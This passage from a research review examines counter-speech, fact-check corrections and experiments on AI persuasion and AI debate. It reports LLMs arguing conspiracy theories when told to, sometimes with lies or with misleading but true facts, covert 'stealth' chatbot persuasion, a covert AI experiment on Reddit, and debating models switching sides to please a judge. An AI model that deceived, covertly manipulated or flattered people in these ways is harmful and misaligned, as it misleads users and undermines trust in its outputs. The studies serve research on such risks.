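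The researchers then checked whether the recipients' later posts attracted more votes and longer discussions, and mostly found no effect. Recipients praised for moral integrity by a human-looking account did get more votes afterwards (p = 0.048), but this result was not significant after correction for the number of tests. People who won a bot's lottery posted less than the control group. The awards were a weak treatment, and the researchers were looking for an indirect effect on people who read what the recipients wrote later, so these results are weak evidence about how a direct rebuttal affects the people who read it.

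Oda and colleagues considered but did not run the most relevant experiment, in which GPT-4 would have written a public comment to go with each award. This would have let them test effects on observers. They dropped the idea because the comments were generic and repetitive, and they feared annoying the community. A current LLM could probably write better comments.

### Corrections of false news

Social media users usually don't respond when a stranger corrects them. Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*, cite an earlier observational study in which Twitter users ignored 73 percent of corrections. This makes it hard to start a conversation with the person being corrected, but onlookers can still read an unanswered correction.

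Martel and colleagues studied what makes people respond to corrections. They found Twitter users who had shared one of 11 false political articles in late 2019, and publicly corrected 1,456 of them. The corrections came from twelve automated accounts that looked human, which politely questioned the story and linked to a fact-check on Snopes. Half the accounts appeared to belong to Democrats and half to Republicans. Some accounts first followed the user and liked three of their tweets.

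Being on the same political side as the account made no detectable difference by itself. Among users on the same side, following them first increased the chance of a response by 6.6 percentage points (p = 0.042), but most of the increase was in responses that resisted the correction. When the account first followed users on the other side, 18 percent of its corrections failed to arrive, compared with 4 to 6 percent in the other groups, probably because users had blocked the account.

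Mosleh and colleagues (2021) used data from the same experiment and found that users retweeted more low-quality, partisan and toxic content after being corrected. The researchers had randomly assigned the day on which each user received the correction, so they could compare users who had already been corrected with users who had not.

This is the clearest sign in these experiments that correcting someone in public can make their behaviour worse. It doesn't contradict the research in which corrections rarely strengthened false beliefs. Martel and colleagues suggest that the effect may be limited to what people share without paying much attention, not what they believe.

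Worse retweets also harm onlookers, but these onlookers are the user's own followers, many of whom never saw the correction. Suppose the man in the hospital thread reacts by sharing five extra false stories, 100 followers see each one, and each viewing moves a follower 0.4 points away from the truth. The total harm is 200 points, forty times the 5-point shift in the man's own beliefs. The target's reaction hardly mattered in the earlier sum because the only part of it counted there was the change in his own beliefs.

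### Whose behaviour the experiments measured

| Experiment | What it measured in the direct target | What it measured in onlookers |
|---|---|---|
| Gennaro and colleagues | Deletions, later xenophobic tweets | Likes and retweets of the tweet |
| Podolak and colleagues | Nothing | Engagement with the tweet |
| Bär and colleagues | Deletions, later hateful posts, toxicity | Nothing |
| Hemphill and colleagues | Later insults | Votes on the bot's reply |
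| Foote and colleagues | Later toxicity, removals and activity | Nothing (private chat) |
| Martel and colleagues | Responses to the correction | Nothing |
| Mosleh and colleagues | Quality and tone of later retweets | Nothing |

Researchers mostly measured effects on the direct target, and when they measured onlookers, they counted clicks. None of these experiments asked the readers of a live thread what they believed, what they thought of the group under attack, or whether they considered the post acceptable. So the results for direct targets, whether disappointing or encouraging, are not evidence of how well public replies work on onlookers. Wang and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the effects of chatbot counter-speech on bystanders "remain largely unexplored".

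*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2025) analyses more than 130,000 conversations on German Twitter over four years from 2015, without running an experiment. The least hate followed when people stated a plain opinion without insults, even if they offered no facts. The finding covers everyone who went on to post, including onlookers who joined in, but not the majority who stayed silent. The researchers matched similar cases to make the comparison fairer, but people may still be more likely to write a calm reply in a discussion that was never going to turn nasty.

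There are two main obstacles to measuring onlookers directly. The first is that outside researchers can't tell who has read a reply. Platforms hold detailed records of what users see, but rarely share them. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues point out in *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) that platforms constantly run large experiments of their own, mostly undisclosed, and work with only a few chosen academics. People who like a post or join the thread leave a public trace, but they are unusual readers, and the reply may affect which readers do so.

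The second obstacle is that everyone in a thread can see a public reply. A researcher can randomly choose which posters to answer, but can't normally show a reply to half of a thread's readers and hide it from the rest, so the thread has to be the unit of random assignment.

### How to measure the readers of a thread

Most of these experiments already randomised threads in effect, since a reply to one user's post reached everyone who read the thread beneath it. Researchers would need to add a way of questioning the readers. In outline, they could do the following:

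1. Recruit several thousand regular readers of some large forums, and get their permission to record which threads they open, for example with a browser extension.
2. When someone posts a suitable false or hateful claim, let chance decide whether a bot answers it or posts a harmless remark about something else.
3. About a week later, send the readers a survey on many subjects, including the claims in the threads they opened.
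4. Compare readers who opened threads with a real answer with readers who opened threads with the harmless remark.

The thread without a rebuttal gets a harmless remark so that both threads show the same number of comments. Otherwise, the extra comment might attract different readers to the thread with the rebuttal, and the comparison would no longer be fair. The remark might bring a hateful post extra attention, as Gennaro and colleagues feared, so a forum's moderators would have to agree to it.

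Researchers should also question only people who opened the replies. If a rebuttal moves its readers by 0.1 SD, but only a tenth of the people who scroll past the post read it, the average effect on everyone who scrolls past is 0.01 SD. Detecting an effect a tenth the size takes a hundred times as many people, or about 160,000 in each group instead of 1,600.

Randomising threads raises the numbers again. People who read the same thread tend to have similar interests and see the same other comments, so 20 readers of one thread provide less information than 20 readers of 20 different threads. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required sample by

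1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of readers questioned in each thread, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from differences between threads. With 20 readers per thread and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. The experiment would need about 3,100 readers in each group, spread over some 156 threads. That is a large study, but not much larger than several of the survey experiments on corrections.

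Researchers may find it harder to get permission for these experiments than to find readers. Oda and colleagues report that Reddit has become stricter about automated accounts after abuses of LLMs, the best known of which was a covert AI experiment on the forum r/changemyview. Reddit also "shadow banned" two of the team's accounts during their experiment, hiding the accounts' posts from other users. An openly labelled bot with the moderators' support would avoid most of these problems, but a labelled reply is a different treatment from one that seems to come from an ordinary user.

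Condom-Tibau and colleagues recommend moving experiments to Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders write their own apps, feeds and moderation tools. Researchers there could randomise readers instead of threads by giving volunteers an app that shows a reply to half of them, hides it from the rest, and records who scrolled far enough to see it. This would deal with both obstacles and remove the need for the multiplier.

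The volunteers might not be typical readers, and Bluesky's users are not typical of the public. The app would also have to hide all responses to the reply, or the control group could work out what it had said. The researchers would then measure the combined effect of the reply and any argument it started, both of which someone reading a live thread would see.

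## Experiments in which AI argues with people one to one

Bots that reply to people in public seldom improve those people's behaviour, but that doesn't show that those people can't be persuaded. In another group of experiments, each participant talks privately with an AI that is trying to persuade them, then reports what they believe. There are no onlookers, so the researchers measure only direct targets. For private conversation, the results mostly contradict the first half of the hypothesis, which is that direct targets don't change their minds.

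### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known of these studies, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. An LLM, GPT-4 Turbo, summarised each theory in a sentence, and participants rated the summary from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). In the treatment group, the LLM then responded to each person's evidence over three rounds of conversation. The control group talked with it about a neutral topic. The conversations took about eight minutes, and all participants knew they were talking to an AI.

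Belief fell by about 20 percent. The drop was 16.8 points larger than the control group's in the first experiment and 12.3 points larger in the second. When the researchers questioned participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, the effect had not measurably faded. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand corrected the data, reducing the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The 20 percent fall and its persistence over two months still held.

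Most participants still believed their theory afterwards. Only 27 percent of the treated group in the first experiment ended below the midpoint of the scale. Neither experiment varied whether there was an audience, so they don't show how much arguing in public makes the man in the hospital thread harder to persuade.

### Which part of the conversation did the work

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed the treatment one feature at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 people.

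| Experiment | Version | Average fall in belief, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Original treatment | 10.9 |
| First | AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| First | Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
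| Second | Original treatment, with a newer LLM | 14.6 |
| Second | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Second | Chat about something unrelated | 1.4 |

Only removing the evidence clearly weakened the effect. An earlier version of the paper, also called *Just the facts*, reported no effect without counter-evidence, whereas the new version reports a small, statistically significant one. However, the first experiment had no control group. If its participants' belief would have fallen by 1.4 points anyway, as the control group's did in the second experiment, persuasion without facts lowered it by only 2 or 3 points. Some effect would not be surprising, since the AI still told people that the theory was false.

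The other comparisons in the first experiment are less precise than they look in the table. Each could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect. The warning, for example, may have reduced the effect by as much as 6 points or not at all. Wood and Quinn's average for warnings, 0.38 SD, would be about 6 points here, so the two findings are compatible.

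Calling the conversation a debate did not noticeably make people more resistant to changing their minds. Having friends and family who shared the belief did not make them much more resistant either. Among the quarter of participants with the most support from people close to them, the second experiment's full treatment still lowered belief by 7.3 points more than the unrelated chat did. This is some evidence against the idea that people hold such beliefs mainly out of loyalty to a group. It is weaker evidence about whether people resist to avoid losing face, because no friend or relative could see the answers.

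### AI against champion debaters

Conspiracy theories might be unusually easy to rebut, because so much evidence against them already exists. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on changing political opinions instead, and compares AI with people who are good at arguing. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

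In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten British policy positions. Champion debaters chose the positions, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people's views 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a chat about a non-political topic did. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and ordinary members of an online research panel by 8.2.

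The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This coaching narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

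The slower AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation compared with 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims correlated closely with how much people changed their views, while the number of accurate claims correlated less closely. People whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect that the partner was making things up. Schopenhauer's joke about the boiling sea relied on an audience that couldn't check the physics, and participants here had similar trouble checking several dozen claims in a quarter of an hour.

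The result for the slower AI is the relevant one for public replies. People read about six of its messages, each containing about two checkable claims. A single reply of that length under the hospital post would make perhaps two claims. An AI probably has little advantage over a well-informed person in writing one such reply, but it can answer thousands of posts.

The effects on political opinion also faded. When 2,782 of the participants answered the same questions again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. In the fourth experiment, AI had raised more money for Save the Children than canvassers had, but months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

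### When the AI argues for the false claim

If people are persuaded by seeing many apparent facts, an AI should also be able to argue them into a false belief. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An LLM then argued for or against it, with permission to lie in three of the experiments.

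With its usual safeguards, GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. The sizes of these effects did not differ significantly. When the AI argued for the theory, participants rated its arguments as stronger and said they had learned more. However, arguing against the theory produced more very large changes. In the experiment with a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points away from the theory, while 7 percent moved that far towards it.

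In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Belief in the theory then rose by only 4.6 points when the model was told to promote it, and still fell by 11.0 points when the model was told to argue against it. The rise was smaller partly because, in 15 percent of conversations, the model did not promote the theory as instructed and often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept nearly two-thirds of its earlier effect, because it could choose facts that were true but misleading. An operator who checks a bot's claims one at a time would miss this selective use of facts.

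Companies can build stronger safeguards than that instruction. In the last experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only about a fifth of the conversations when told to, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

Corrections worked well. After the version of GPT-4o without safeguards had promoted a theory, a second conversation rebutting its false claims lowered belief in the theory by 19 points, to below its starting level. But these participants got the rebuttal straight away, and the researchers told them that the AI had misled them. Someone who reads a persuasive falsehood in a thread may never see a rebuttal, and whoever posted it won't tell them it was false.

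### What participants would have told other people

The last experiment, with 1,272 people, comes closest to providing evidence about onlookers. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues scored each post as supporting or opposing the theory.

After the AI argued against the theory, the share of participants who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Promoting the theory had a much smaller effect. The share who would post in support rose by 9 points after conversations with Claude and Grok and by 4 after conversations with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Few participants talked with each model, though, so a rise of several points may well be real.

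The researchers also say that arguing against a theory had a 28 times larger effect on posts than promoting it, but that comparison includes all the conversations in which GPT-5.2 refused to promote anything. Among conversations where the models followed instructions, the ratio was about three to one, which is the better guide to how people respond.

A likely reason for the gap is that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect. Even among participants whose own belief had not moved in the AI's direction, arguing against the theory had the larger effect on sharing. If that holds outside the experiment, a private conversation could help onlookers who never see it, by changing what the person the AI argued with posts next.

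There are reasons to doubt that it would. The posts were exercises that nobody else read, so the experiment measured what participants said they would share. Foote and colleagues' private chats didn't improve what real Reddit users later wrote, and people's retweets got worse after the public corrections that Mosleh and colleagues studied. A useful follow-up would repeat the mock-post experiment with half the participants corrected in front of an audience.

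### Reading a message instead of having a conversation

An onlooker can't interrupt, ask a question or raise an objection without joining the thread, so it matters how much of an AI's persuasive effect remains when people only read.

In *Just the Facts*, the single message kept an estimated 79 percent of the conversation's effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found a smaller share in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three experiments with 76,977 British adults, they compared conversations on political issues with a 200-word persuasive message. The conversations were 41 percent more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52 percent more persuasive with GPT-4.5, so the message alone achieved roughly two-thirds of the effect.

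Arguing with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories much more than reading a fact sheet did. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited people who suspected a conspiracy in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Some talked with an AI that argued against their theory, and others read a list of what was known about the event.

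| Subject | What people read | Effect of reading, in points | Effect of conversation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' own conspiracy theories | One tailored AI message | 10.3 | 13.1 |
| British politics, GPT-4o | 200-word AI message | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| British politics, GPT-4.5 | 200-word AI message | 6.9 | 10.5 |
| Trump shooting | List of known facts | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Kirk shooting | List of known facts | 1.0 | 7.5 |

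*All effects are relative to a control group. Some figures are calculated from the published differences.*

None of these studies gave both groups the same content. The conversations contained more material than the messages, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, ten more claims would account for most or all of the gap they found between conversations and messages, and the back-and-forth would add little. This is only a correlation, but it fits the later result for the AI held to human speed.

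The more important difference was that the list of facts didn't include an argument. It covered what was known about the shooting, and people had to work out what that meant for their theory, while the AI addressed the theory directly. After the Trump shooting, when there was little to report, the AI focused more on urging caution and asking what evidence would count. Facts seem to persuade when an argument connects them to the claim, which a public reply can do in a few sentences. A bare link to a page of statistics is more like the list, since readers have to make the connection themselves.

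Two other sources find no difference between reading and talking, but both are weak evidence. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, had 200 people either discuss five policy questions in Hebrew on the messaging app Telegram or read a paragraph on each. People changed 18.4 percent of their answers after reading an AI's paragraphs and 19.2 percent after chatting with one. With human partners, the figures were 21.2 and 23.6 percent. Each group had only 50 people, and no control group answered the questions twice without reading or discussing anything, so some of the changes may be the kind of inconsistency that produces false backfires. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found no significant difference between the two formats, but it had only eight results for single messages and four for conversations. Those results also measure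 how persuasive LLMs are relative to humans, so they don't directly show whether talking persuades people more than reading.

### Whether the argument has to be written for the reader

In *Just the Facts*, the AI wrote each person a single static message that responded to that person's own reasons, whereas an onlooker in a thread reads a reply to someone else's reasons.

Tailoring arguments to the participant may not matter much on political issues. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave some of their LLMs information about the participant, including the person's starting opinion and explanation of it. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalization they tried added as much as a full point. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) reviewed three earlier studies of AI-written political messages, and none found that targeted messages changed attitudes significantly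 more than untargeted ones.

The test in conversations probably understates the value of answering someone's reasons, because even an AI with no information about the participants could respond to objections they raised in the chat. Conspiracy theories may also be different, since two people can believe the same theory because of different evidence. Nobody in these experiments read a well-argued message about their conspiracy theory that had been written for another believer. The list of facts was impersonal, but it wasn't an argument, so it doesn't show how well such a message would work.

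How well a reply suits an onlooker therefore depends on how much the onlooker has in common with the person it answers. The man in the hospital thread says that managers would publish flattering numbers, so a reply that explains who audits the figures will suit every reader with the same suspicion. It won't help a reader whose uncle was sent home from the emergency department, and she can't mention him without joining the thread.

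Researchers could measure this directly using the thousands of existing transcripts in which an AI argues with a believer. They could show each transcript to a second person who believes the same theory, and compare how much the two people change their minds. Sorting the second group by whether they gave the same reasons for their belief as the first person would separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of taking part in the conversation. No such experiment seems to have been published. The closest work, such as *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), has people watch one AI persuade another.

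### Eight weeks of hints against one open argument

Reading a message that a researcher puts in front of you is still not like reading a feed. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, come closer to ordinary conditions. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 Americans use it for four weeks. They then randomly divided these people into three groups for the next eight:

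- For the first group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.
- The second group used the ordinary chatbot.
- The third group also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 SD, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. In a yes-or-no vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

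One reason is that the chatbot seldom delivered the stealthy message. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the stealth group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added an economics story and conversation prompts to create openings. Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who did get the message moved by only 0.068 SD. The stealthy passages were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 for the open message, and they came up while the user was trying to do something else.

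Timing also exaggerates the contrast. Participants in the open conversation answered the questions immediately afterwards, whereas someone in the stealth group might have read the last hint weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations gave the chatbot a chance to deliver its message in the day before the final survey, the estimated effect of getting the message was 0.14 SD. This comparison is less reliable because it selects people by how they behaved during the experiment, but it suggests that forgetting explains some of the tenfold gap.

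A reply in a feed shares features with both treatments. Like the open conversation, it argues plainly about the subject, and someone who has just read the hospital post has a reason to care about the answer. Like the hints, it is about 50 words long, the reader was probably looking for something else, and any survey that measured its effect properly would come days later. The stealth result is the better guide for most people scrolling past, although the open conversation is a better guide for the few who open the replies to find out whether the claim is true.

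The stealth experiment provides separate estimates of the two most important quantities in the earlier sum. The share of people reached, *a*, was about a half, and the shift among those people, *b*, was 0.068 SD. On a 100-point scale with an SD of 25, *b* is 1.7 points, or 3.5 using the estimate from the last day. The open conversation's effect would be 9 points on the same scale. Experiments on witnessed corrections typically found effects of about 3 points, but they measured belief in factual claims, while Velez and colleagues measured support for a policy.

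If *b* is 1.7 instead of 3, the total for the hospital thread falls from +475 to +215. If one in ten of the people who read the reply gave it as much attention as they would give an open conversation and moved by 9 points, while the rest moved by 1.7, the average would be about 2.4 points and the total about +360.

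## Experiments in which people watch AI systems argue

In the one-to-one experiments, the AI was always trying to persuade the person reading its messages. In other experiments, people watched an argument in which at least one side was an AI, then said what they thought. These spectators are more like the people scrolling past the hospital thread, though they had usually agreed to pay attention and some had to pick a winner.

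### IBM's Project Debater

IBM started work in 2012 on Project Debater, a system meant to hold a live spoken debate with a human champion. It predates current chatbots and worked quite differently. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021), in *An autonomous debating system*, describe how it prepared its speeches:

1. It searched about 400 million newspaper articles for sentences that made a claim about the motion or gave evidence on it, and classified each sentence as for or against.
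2. It added general arguments, quotations and analogies that people had written or edited in advance. If the motion was to ban something, for example, it could use a stock argument about black markets.
3. It listed claims the opponent might make, converted the opponent's speech to text, checked which of those claims had come up, and chose a response.
4. It removed repetition, grouped the remaining arguments by theme and fitted them into a template.

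In tests on 78 motions, about 42 percent of the words came from the newspaper search and only about 14 percent were in rebuttals. Audiences therefore heard something more like a prepared speech than an argument in a comment thread.

Project Debater made its public debut in February 2019, arguing for subsidising preschools against Harish Natarajan, a former European universities champion. Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* puts the live audience at about 800 people. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave two four-minute speeches and a two-minute closing statement. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained votes won.

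Natarajan won the debate by 17 points. Before it, 79 percent of the audience supported subsidies and 13 percent opposed them. Support fell to 62 percent, according to WRAL TechWire's *How long will it be before an Artificial Intelligence can beat a human at debating?*, and opposition rose to 30 percent, according to Synced (2019).

This is weak evidence about persuasion. As Slonim and colleagues point out, Project Debater could win over at most 21 percent of the audience, while Natarajan could win over 87 percent. There was also no control group. If a tenth of the people on each side had switched by chance, support would have dropped from 79 to about 72 percent without anyone being persuaded. Since everybody heard both speakers, the vote measures only the difference between their effects.

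Almost 60 percent of the audience said Project Debater had enriched their knowledge of the subject, and only 20 percent said so of Natarajan. Opinion still moved away from Project Debater's side, possibly because Natarajan argued the money would do more good elsewhere, so people could accept every fact about preschools and still change sides. In the one-to-one experiments, AIs that made more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, but they had no opponent offering a different interpretation of the facts.

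Project Debater did better in two debates before smaller audiences in June 2018, winning one and nearly tying the other. IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate* reports that most of the audience at the debate on subsidising space exploration again said they had learned more from the system than from its opponent, the Israeli champion Noa Ovadia.

In the published evaluation, raters judged the speaker and weren't asked whether they had changed their minds about the motion. Paid raters read speeches on the 78 motions and imagined themselves in a debate audience. They scored Project Debater's opening speeches above those of every other automatic system and slightly below those of human experts. Other raters read an opening speech by Project Debater, a human's speech against the motion and Project Debater's response. For 64 percent of the motions, their average score was at least 4 out of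 5 for agreement that Project Debater's performance was "decent".

### Debate as a way of checking an AI's answers

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using debates between AIs to train AI systems. People train these systems partly by judging their answers, which becomes difficult when the questions are too hard for the people. In a debate, two equally capable AIs defend opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides which is right. Developers can then use the verdict to train the debaters. Irving and his colleagues assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

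Each debater tries to convince only the judge, and in most experiments neither can concede, because the researchers have told each one what to defend. If judges end up better informed, arguing with an opponent who won't concede can help the people watching. If the debaters instead learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, the result will be closer to what Schopenhauer described.

Results up to 2025 were mixed, according to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In early experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and found that debate worked better than hearing from a single advocate. Khan and colleagues (2024) also found that debate helped in this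 situation, especially when the debaters were more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used LLMs as judges and found that when the debaters had no such hidden information, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that debate also worked better than a single advocate among people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change.

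### What people concluded after reading a debate

Carro and colleagues analysed answers from 507 people in five experiments. They chose ten subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. About half of the people in each experiment held the wrong general belief. The researchers arranged this through their choice of subjects and by randomly dropping some responses from the larger group.

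Participants then chose between two more specific statements. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that it paid for exploratory research and then decided that such flights weren't viable. Participants next read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the statements in up to 100 words per turn, and then chose again. In another experiment, the final question was about a related statement. In a third, participants questioned a single AI defending one of the two statements instead of reading a debate.

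| What participants did | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 20.2% | 12.4% |
| Questioned one AI | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

The 16-point rise after a debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but with only 92 people, the final score of 57.6 percent is not clearly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Because the group started at 41 percent, a debate that merely confused everyone into guessing would also have raised its score.

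Confusion is an unlikely explanation, because nineteen people switched to the right answer and only four switched away from it. If people had started guessing, about half of the 38 who were right at first would have ended up wrong. Most of the improvement came from people with the wrong general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20 to 44 percent, although this rise was not significant on its own after correcting for the number of tests.

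The 16-point figure is probably too high. Participants in two further experiments also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Their accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent in one experiment and from 50.5 to 54.3 percent in the other, but neither rise was statistically significant. Pooling these participants with the original 92 gives 324 readers, whose accuracy rose by about 10 points, from 48 to 59 percent. Fifty-eight switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The debates helped, but about four in ten readers still chose the wrong answer afterward.

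Questioning a single AI changed the answers of 42.5 percent of participants, compared with 25 percent for the debate, but the debate changed answers in a better direction. The single AI didn't improve accuracy because it defended the right statement in some conversations and the wrong one in others, so the changes cancelled out. It also raised participants' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while the debate raised it from 58 to 68.

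This supports Mill's condition that the bystander must hear both sides. A false post with no replies is like the single AI defending the wrong statement, and a good reply turns it into a short debate. The comparison between the two groups is not clean, though, because participants who questioned the single AI had a conversation, while those who saw the debate only read it. By a rough calculation, the difference between the two groups' changes in accuracy is only just significant (p ≈ 0.03).

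### How far the result applies to a thread

People who reply in a thread might hope that one good reply will also make readers doubt similar rumours. Carro and colleagues say the benefit of a debate appeared to carry over to related questions, but their data don't establish this. Accuracy on the related questions was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction). The two debate groups' final scores were almost identical, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from 15 points in favour of one group to 13 in favour of the other.

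Carro and colleagues also deliberately picked subjects on which people have weak beliefs. They suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and less when it must overturn an existing belief. If they are right, debate should help onlookers who have never thought about the hospital's admissions policy more than it helps those reading a thread about abortion, who probably already have firm views.

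The debaters defending false statements also had a handicap. Their instructions required them to argue in line with the false general belief, so one had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner while its opponent cited Concorde. Someone spreading misinformation could admit that Concorde flew and lie only about American policy. In the one-to-one experiments, an AI limited to accurate claims could still promote conspiracy theories by choosing its facts carefully, and readers of a debate might find that kind of argument harder to recognize as misleading.

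Readers' confidence roughly indicated whether they were right. In a combined analysis of people who had read debates, 61 percent chose the right answer overall, compared with 75 percent of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more.

Onlookers also see what other onlookers think. In one experiment, two to four people discussed the debate in a chat room after reading it, and their accuracy barely changed (63.0 percent before the discussion, 62.2 percent after). When three people read the same debate and voted without discussing it, the majority was right 62.5 percent of the time, up from 43.1 percent for the same groups before the debate.

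The results for AI judges in groups were less reassuring. Carro and colleagues gave the judges in each group different starting beliefs and had them discuss the debates. In groups of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer in 16.5 percent of cases and a wrong answer in 8.6 percent. In groups of different models with different personas, they gave up a right answer in 11.1 percent of cases and a wrong answer in 27.8 percent. Among people, discussion moved about as many towards the right answer as away from it, so the result is more relevant to platforms that might use several copies of one LLM to decide which posts are false.

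### The advantage of speaking second

In that study, both debaters wrote each round's argument at the same time, and the researchers showed half the debates in the opposite order. They did this because of their earlier work on debates in which the sides take turns.

In a debate with three rounds of alternating speeches, the second speaker can answer all three of the first speaker's arguments, but the first speaker can answer only the second speaker's first two. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of speaking order in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. Four LLMs debated one another on 145 questions without a factual answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and another LLM, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winners. Each pair of models received 290 verdicts, so the second speaker would win about 145 if order made no difference. In every pairing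 except one, second speakers won more than about 162, the threshold for statistical significance.

There are several reasons not to apply this directly to people reading a thread:

- **No person judged these debates.** In the 2026 study, debates made people more accurate but had mixed effects on LLMs. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, for example, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that fall was not quite significant. An LLM's verdicts are therefore a poor substitute for a person's.
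- **The question mattered more than the order.** On a typical question, about 86 percent of the verdicts in these debates went to the same side, regardless of which models were arguing.
- **The speakers may not have had equally good sides.** One model chose its side after reading a description of a judge who would disagree with its usual view, and it often switched sides to please that judge. The real judge had no such opinions, and the models were generally more persuasive when defending their usual views. If the model that chose also tended to speak first, some of the second speaker's advantage came from having the better side.

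Still, the result fits Stöckel and colleagues' suspicion that people reading social media comments are influenced most by whatever they read last. Natarajan also spoke after Project Debater in every round, including the closing statements, so order may have contributed to his win.

Counter-speech always comes second because it replies to a post. If order affects people as it affected the AI judge, the account replying to the hospital post starts with an advantage, and so does anyone who posts a false reply under a true story. The advantage may not last, because the man can answer the reply and have the last word. An automated account could always answer again, but that would prolong the argument. Many platforms also sort comments by popularity, so the last comment written is often not the last one people read.

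### Seeing someone give in, or refuse to

The debaters in these experiments never changed their positions. In a real thread, onlookers sometimes see the person being challenged concede, but more often see them defend their position more stubbornly.

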